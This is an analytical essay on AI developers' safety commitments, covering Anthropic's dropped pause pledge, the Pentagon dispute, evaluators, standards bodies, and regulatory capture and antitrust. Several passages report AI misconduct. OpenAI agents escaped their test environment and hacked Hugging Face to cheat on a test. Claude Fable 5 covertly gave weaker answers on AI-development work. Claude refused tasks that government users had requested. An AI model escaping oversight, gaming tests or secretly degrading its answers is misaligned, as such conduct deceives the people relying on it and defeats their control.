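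The footnote did make Anthropic's promise conditional, as its defenders can point out. But Williams and Freund trace that exception to the first version of the policy, in 2023, where it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to think the promise was nearly firm, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Because the company changed the wording through its own procedure before any pause came due, it is hard to prove that it broke a promise, but the case that it let people believe something misleading is much stronger.

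Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would either abandon under pressure or escape by arguing that its own models added little risk. They still thought that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that calling the risk unacceptable in a report while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering new transparency. By the summer of 2026 four companies had weakened their pause commitments, though that doesn't show that Anthropic's change was the cause.

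Williams and Freund object that Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot, and that the company itself decides whether those conditions are met. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy California's SB 53, while it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework." The law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary document is easier to drop. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quotes the company's assurance that under the law transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly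 later." Two months afterward, Anthropic abandoned the pause pledge. It did so openly, with an announcement and a long explanation, but the law didn't prevent it.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the compliance document covers nuclear risks and cyberattacks, both of which Anthropic removed from the policy in version 3.0. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the measures and catastrophic risks that matter most to it, and that laws define "catastrophic risk" in their own ways. Those are reasonable grounds for two documents, but having two makes it harder for an outsider to tell which promises the state can enforce.

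### Commitments kept at a cost

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head three days after the company published version 3.0, is the closest thing to a fair test of Hermle and Leicht's theory about funders.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of its model Claude, and that Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or use in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally found it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off its systems within 180 days and barred contractors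 from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic's executives said this could cost billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to CGTN (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations. The statute concerned sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," and she found that this didn't describe a company enforcing its contract limits in good faith. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her observation that the Pentagon had continued to pursue work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

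In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that the motive didn't matter. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude that had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and hadn't been thinking of an American company that openly builds in safety limits. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but as of mid-November contractors still faced legal risk if they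 relied on its models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic's dispute with the government is strong evidence that a developer can keep a commitment under pressure. Anthropic could have signed and chose not to, and its investors didn't force it to give in. The best evidence that the limits changed the product is the government's own complaint that Claude refused to do things, though Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited. But these were limits on what a customer could do, so they are weaker evidence of whether the company would obey a threshold that stopped its own research.

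The other case concerns research directly. In his November 2026 essay, most of which proposes legislation, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January." Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights before starting. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

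*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since no outsider saw the original date or will see the new one. In the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The writer concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes that something was delayed. But the company's new products came out in September and November as usual, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

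Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had objected more broadly to earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." By Amodei's account, the November delay was ad hoc. He says the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard and doesn't mention a policy threshold that obliged it to wait. The delay is therefore evidence about Anthropic's leaders, but weaker evidence that written rules constrain them. It also shows that the company thought it could wait six weeks alone. That is slight evidence against the claim that stopping alone is futile, although Karnofsky had been thinking of pauses that might last years.

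### Whether a rule still binds an author who can rewrite it

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Nobody else can block a change. On May 14, 2025, the company took sophisticated insiders off the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month it first activated ASL-3. It reasoned that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the filter, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. This may be correct, but the rule became easier to meet just as it began to apply, which is awkward for those who argue that the policy constrains the company.

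A LessWrong commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, writing, "That's not how commitments work." On this view, Anthropic had only been describing its intentions and should have said so.

Karnofsky, who never claimed that the rules were unbreakable, thinks they work if missing them is embarrassing and employees know that a change will need a public explanation. That could be true of the weapons filter but not of the pause. The company did the work on the filter because changing course would have been awkward and compliance was achievable. Its leaders decided that complying with the pause would require far too great a sacrifice, and they accepted the embarrassment. The defenders' view therefore depends on how hard it is for a developer to rewrite its own rule. If it is easy, the rule will hold only as long as the people in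 charge agree with it.

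## The case for treating developers differently by their commitments

A promise that its author can rewrite may still be useful to outsiders. A bank choosing a model, or a government deciding whom to trust with a dangerous one, has reason to prefer a developer that publishes rules and lets people check them. Sorting means treating developers differently, in law, contracts, access or cooperation, according to their safety commitments. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

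1. Some AI models can cause very great harm.
2. Developers differ in how carefully they build, test and guard such models.
3. Outsiders can judge a developer's care partly from what it commits to do and what it lets others check.
4. So access to models, contracts, joint work and legal permission may depend on those commitments and checks.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports the premise about harm. OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast, but the incident showed that models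 can attack third parties without being told to.

In support of the premise about care, Amodei argues in his November essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. Whether someone can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trained it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good reason to think care matters, but it is weaker evidence that the leading companies differ much in how careful they are. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If every company has the problem, that supports binding all of them more than it supports favoring the ones with the best documents.

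The most doubtful premise is that we can judge how careful a developer is. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, a company hides its failures when a good report is profitable enough, so a contract or license that depends on the report would make hiding more tempting. Outside checking is supposed to fix this. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the developers that have let evaluators in don't show them everything an employee would see, because they want to protect their intellectual property and full access is expensive and annoying.

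Treating developers differently could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose one developer spends six weeks on extra tests while its rival releases a model at once and takes the customers. If banks bought only from developers that admit outside evaluators, the rival would gain much less from its head start. Similarly, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes among its criteria for good policy on automated AI research that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. Amodei's Race to the Top already relies on recruits and customers to sort developers in a mild, informal way.

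### How far sorting can go

Ranking developers publicly is the mildest way to treat them differently by their commitments. The Midas Project, for example, has graded companies that signed the Seoul commitments, and nobody has to act on its grades.

A buyer can also make a commitment a condition of a contract, for example by requiring limits on how a model is used. The Pentagon did the opposite when it dropped Anthropic for keeping its limits on the use of Claude, so a government that sorts developers by their commitments won't necessarily favor the most cautious.

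Companies can make commitments a condition of working together. The White House Accord comes close to this, since its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that if these meetings let rivals discuss safety without breaking antitrust law, they could matter more than the Accord's safety pledges, which go little further than existing ones.

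A developer can refuse access to a model. In July 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs software vulnerabilities. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model would initially go only to governments and trusted partners. Anthropic's limits on rival AI research with Claude Fable 5 are more contentious than Google's choice among customers because they affect other developers.

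The harshest way to treat developers differently is to legally bar some of them from training or releasing a model. The nearest American example is the White House's temporary export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* attributes to security concerns. The ban came even though Anthropic had one of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry. Officials were worried about what the models could do in a cyberattack, so the ban was based on the models' capabilities rather than Anthropic's commitments.

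### What the leading developers proposed in 2026

Amodei's September plan begins by placing evaluators from an outside body, such as METR, inside companies. They would have ongoing access like an employee's and would check whether the company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains models as well as the finished products. At this stage each company still writes much of the standard that the evaluators apply, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could be found breaking.

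Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and OpenAI followed. Amodei asked governments to require them at other frontier companies, but until a government does, a company that declines loses only whatever credit it would have gained. Under the next part of the plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Because some of this coordination is legally difficult, Amodei thinks it needs government support. After that, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

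His November essay relies much more on law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the legislation would require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The legislation would also require evaluators inside companies, and a company would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

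The remaining element is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a more advanced one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already makes its frontier models wait 14 days, except for safety work. That is less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei wants from Congress.

A developer couldn't opt out of this law, and obeying it wouldn't protect the developer from negligence lawsuits. States could set stricter rules in most areas. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

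In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a different proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He recommended a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

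The body would choose benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as "frontier-class." It would test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Where security was at stake, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

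At first, developers would submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis would also encourage frontier labs to publish system cards, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research, but a lab that ignored this advice could still pass the tests. He expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige," although even a careless company could earn it by building a powerful model.

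Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. The later bar on release partly answers that complaint. The piece also quotes Eli Tyre, who asked whether a company could escape the tests by never releasing a model and using it only to build stronger ones. The bar on release doesn't help much there, but Amodei's November proposal covers that case.

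FINRA's record is another reason for doubt. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted," FINRA labeled none. Kahn cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory.

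Hassabis's essay led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss setting up such a standards body themselves. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying they would continue with or without the Trump administration. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). By late September, the companies planned to launch the body without the government by early 2027.

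The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the authority would also specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nobody had said publicly what would happen to a developer that failed or refused to join.

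OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has gone furthest in proposing access as a reward. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal for an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Access to frontier models and markets would be the leverage for compliance, so those that declined could be cut off from both.

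### The version aimed at Chinese developers

Applied to China, the argument is roughly that leading American companies publish safety frameworks, filter dangerous requests and have begun to admit outside evaluators, while Chinese developers do less of this and release many of their strongest models with open weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove any safeguards it has. On this view, the United States should keep advanced chips, and perhaps its own models and markets, from Chinese developers while cooperating with companies that meet a higher standard.

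One incident supports part of the contrast. Kahn's newsletter links to a report that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models hindered its defense. The American safeguards were evidently stricter for that task.

Amodei's own case for treating China differently has less to do with safety practice. He says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," supports export controls, and backs three bills aimed at China's supply of chips. He worries about who would hold the power that AI confers, and he expects it to be hard to verify that authoritarian governments keep an agreement. An excellent safety framework at a Chinese developer would resolve neither concern. Governments that excluded such a developer would be sorting by nationality, and it would be misleading to call that a judgment about how careful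 the developer is.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook," and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. China has called for a global AI organization open to every country.

Published pledges also don't divide developers neatly by country. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta hadn't signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and neither had the US or Chinese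 government. If a missing signature were evidence of carelessness, it would count against Google.

Hassabis's plan avoids the problem, at least on paper, because it could apply to any frontier-class model, open or closed, from any country. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would face the same test as Google. But as Kahn points out, a government that built a model for its own military wouldn't need those customers, so it could ignore the test.

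### Equal rules and rewards for promising

A driving test keeps some people off the road regardless of what they have promised. A law can likewise require every large developer to pass a safety test, with no advantage for those that have published commitments. Giving a company a contract, a certificate or a seat at a meeting because it has published a promise rewards the promise itself. People who want to exclude careless developers can support equal tests and reject such rewards.

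| Measure | What decides how a developer fares | Equal rule or reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's evaluators, while voluntary | Whether it lets them in | Reward, mostly reputational, for a promise others can check |
| Amodei's proposed law | Tests, safety thresholds and waiting periods | Equal rule for frontier developers |
| Hassabis's tests, once mandatory | Whether its model passes | Equal rule for frontier models |
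| Altman's forum | Whether it holds a certificate | Depends on what the certificate requires |
| White House Accord | Whether it has signed | Reward, in the form of a place in the meetings |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Could be either |

The most detailed proposals, from Amodei and Hassabis, thus depend very little on published commitments. That makes them easier to defend against the charge of safety-washing, since a developer can't pass a well-designed test by describing itself as careful. The case for sorting developers is strongest where it relies on letting others check them. Checkers can use a published promise to decide what to look for, but the promise alone doesn't have to entitle the company to better treatment.

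California's SB 53 falls between the two. It binds every large frontier developer, but only to a framework the developer writes itself, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. This can discourage the specific promises that would help outsiders judge which developers are careful. A shared minimum would reduce that problem, because a company couldn't lower its obligations below that level by promising less.

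The planned standards authority could write such a minimum, but its members would also have to decide which developers it applies to. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The working group hadn't settled the rules for membership.

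## The case that safety commitments shut out rivals

If the leading developers design a standards body, they will be writing rules for their competitors. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks this is the point of the safety campaign. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow and that eliminate startups and open-weight models. Mistral, the French open-weight developer, makes a related complaint about safety rankings. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, has said that Anthropic's conduct makes the accusation more believable.

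### Stigler's theory of regulation

Economists had a theory of how regulation shuts out rivals long before AI companies existed. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected an industry with political power to seek limits on new competitors or measures against substitute products rather than a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share the money. He pointed out that the federal board that licensed American airlines had not approved any new trunk carriers since 1938.

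Voters put up with this because it costs each of them so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households a dollar a year each and gives ten companies $10 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but households won't take the time to learn about the rule. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads. So did states where railroads mostly hauled freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. States with better roads also set higher limits, so engineering mattered as well as influence.

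For AI, the theory predicts safety rules that resemble what the largest developers already do. Laws in California and New York fit this prediction because they require the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published voluntarily. These companies face little new expense, while a newcomer has to build a testing program from scratch.

Compliance also weighs more on small companies. Suppose a safety law costs any company $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million. Erick Erickson uses this argument against mandatory audits in a Townhall column, though he says Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it. He prefers legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does, and objects that Amodei's September essay didn't mention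 it. Amodei's November proposal would at least leave developers open to negligence lawsuits.

Amodei replied to Sacks's circle that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. Under the law Anthropic proposed in June, the startup in the example would have no obligations, because its revenue and research spending are far below the thresholds. The law would burden a company that had just crossed the thresholds most, and that company may be the one best placed to challenge the leaders.

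Critics also doubt that an exemption proves good intentions. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares Anthropic's thresholds to a plan that Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, promoted during the Depression. Swope wanted government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high, and limited the plan to firms with at least 50 employees. Stigler's theory also allows for exemptions, because he expected small firms to do fairly well under regulation, since politicians respond to the number of companies as well as their size.

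Kahn grants that big restaurant chains find it easier to follow food safety rules than family restaurants do. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is limited, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Amodei himself says that AI's need for computing tends to concentrate economic power. A modest extra cost could matter more in a market with a handful of competitors.

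The theory also predicts that a powerful industry will get what it wants, but Anthropic often hasn't. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Critics accused the company of helping cause the temporary ban on foreign access to its newest models. This is evidence that Anthropic's warnings haven't protected it, but it doesn't rule out the motive, since a company can attempt capture and fail.

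### The ties between METR and Anthropic

Amodei named METR as the kind of evaluator he wanted inside companies. Sacks answered that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." If he is right, evaluators with ties to Anthropic would be judging both Anthropic and its rivals.

Some of the ties between METR and Anthropic are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR before he joined Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges admires the candor but points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.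 Gyges also argues that, regardless of these ties, METR has too few people for the job and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The funding claim spread through a post by the writer Kevin Bass, which drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without endorsing it. Bass alleges that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, help fund two charities, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving said the shares hadn't gone to his organization.

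METR says it runs on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted money from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, though the list ends with "many others." METR does accept a large amount of free model use from developers, which it needs for testing.

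METR's rules used to be looser. In an undated post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits.

Bass's account, as Protos reports it, omits an indirect tie to Anthropic in METR's own list. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending it to donors, and according to Townhall this fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Moskovitz's reply also does not address the fact that a foundation holding Anthropic shares has more to give away when they rise, even if he receives none of the money himself.

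In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that wants "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside companies. Staff move among developers, charities and evaluators, and billionaires who invest in the developers fund the charities. Under METR's conflict policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole arrangement, without relying on anyone having bad intentions, and asks readers to imagine it with BP and Shell as the companies.

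These ties are a good reason to want a second opinion on Anthropic, but they are weaker evidence that METR would help shut out a competitor. METR would have to judge the competitor more harshly than it judged Anthropic, and Bass's allegation concerns favorable reviews of Anthropic. Direct payment has its own problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to pass that test, but it would still be reviewing a paying client.

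### Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a type of model it had previously thought too dangerous for general release. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card that it had limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, including work on the systems that train them and on AI chips. The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* reproduces the paragraph.

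Fable 5 also had limits on cybersecurity and biology, but users could see when those limits sent a request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The limits on AI development would "not be visible to the user," and the model would still answer, but less well. Anthropic estimated that these hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up AI development itself, though the company was uncertain how severe this risk was. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company was especially worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it thought technical limits would stop the people most willing to ignore the terms.

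Researchers noticed the paragraph within hours. Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Ball called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought concentrating these abilities would slow science, including research on cancer and Alzheimer's.

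Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, rejected the safety justification. He argued that Anthropic, which he considered the leading lab at the time, would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Will Brown of the open-source startup Prime Intellect told reporters that Anthropic seemed to be saying it trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

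Anthropic ended the secrecy the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company revised the system card on June 11. Anthropic's apps now send requests that trigger the limit to an Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect to the model through their own software get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic kept the restriction and its argument for it, and warned that the visible limits might at first block more harmless requests.

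*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, defends the part that Anthropic kept. It argues that a company has legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with its product, even if those reasons are mostly commercial, and that the serious mistake was hiding the restriction. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, so the card was not false, but a customer who hadn't read it would have paid for a deliberately weakened answer and taken it for the model's best.

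Anthropic's safety reason for the remaining limit was its worry about developers without adequate safeguards, but the limit depends on the kind of work a user requests, which means it restricts careful and careless developers alike. OpenAI and Google can use their own models for the same work, so the limit matters most to a company trying to catch up with them. That makes it the critics' clearest example of a safety measure that protects an incumbent.

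### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers fear a rule that applies to everyone but that only closed models can satisfy. On July 24, Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models." Nvidia, Meta and Mistral signed, as did OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic didn't. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

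The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, let customers keep control of their data, and stop a few companies from dominating AI. They admit that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can run themselves. Hugging Face's experience during the July attack, when closed American models refused to help, supports this point. The signatories also think outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one.

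The letter also serves business interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic makes money by selling access to models that only it controls. But OpenAI and Google also signed, and they mostly sell closed models too, so business models don't fully explain who signed, though signing requires little of a company.

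Amodei replied three days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He said that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. He rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years.

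The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* argues that these measures could restrict open models without a ban, and that the crackdown on distillation could make Anthropic's modest lead a lasting one. The effect of testing depends largely on what a developer has to do to pass. If a model fails because it can help make a weapon, a closed developer may be able to add a filter and try again, but an open-weight developer can't rely on a filter because users can remove it. Amodei says that testing should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. If testing shows that developers can't reduce the risk, the rule would exclude some open models for a reason unrelated to protecting Anthropic, although Anthropic would still benefit.

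Mistral raised the same problem about rankings after failing the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. It told Axios that the index penalizes open-source work like its own, because the businesses that use an open-weight model decide how to deploy it and can add the controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A ranking that rewards developers for monitoring users will favor those that run their models on their own servers. But an open-weight developer can still describe its tests and answer questions about its policies, and Mistral didn't return the institute's survey. Meta, which has released many open-weight models, came fourth of nine.

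### What antitrust law says about safety

American antitrust law has dealt with this problem in older industries. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In three cases, the Supreme Court considered companies or professionals who said they were protecting the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court held that defendants may show that a restriction helps competition, but may not argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, so an industry that thinks it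 needs an exemption has to ask Congress.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and one of its vice presidents helped run the committee that interpreted the society's boiler safety code. After Hydrolevel won an important customer with a cutoff that included a time delay, he and the committee's chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about such delays. The chairman helped write the answer, which implied that the delays were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product. The Court held the society liable because its officials had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society hadn't approved the scheme.

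This case matters for any body that certifies AI developers. If an official from one company used the planned standards authority's name to cast doubt on a rival's model, the rival could sue both the authority and the company. The authority therefore has a strong reason to keep people from judging their competitors.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a fire safety association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and the proposal to allow it failed by four votes. Opponents of plastic argued that it gives off toxic fumes in a fire. Allied, a steel producer, claimed the legal protection given to lobbying, even lobbying meant to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court refused, because Allied had an economic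 interest in the outcome and had exercised its power inside a private association. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help buyers if they rest on objective expert judgment and procedures that keep interested companies from biasing the result.

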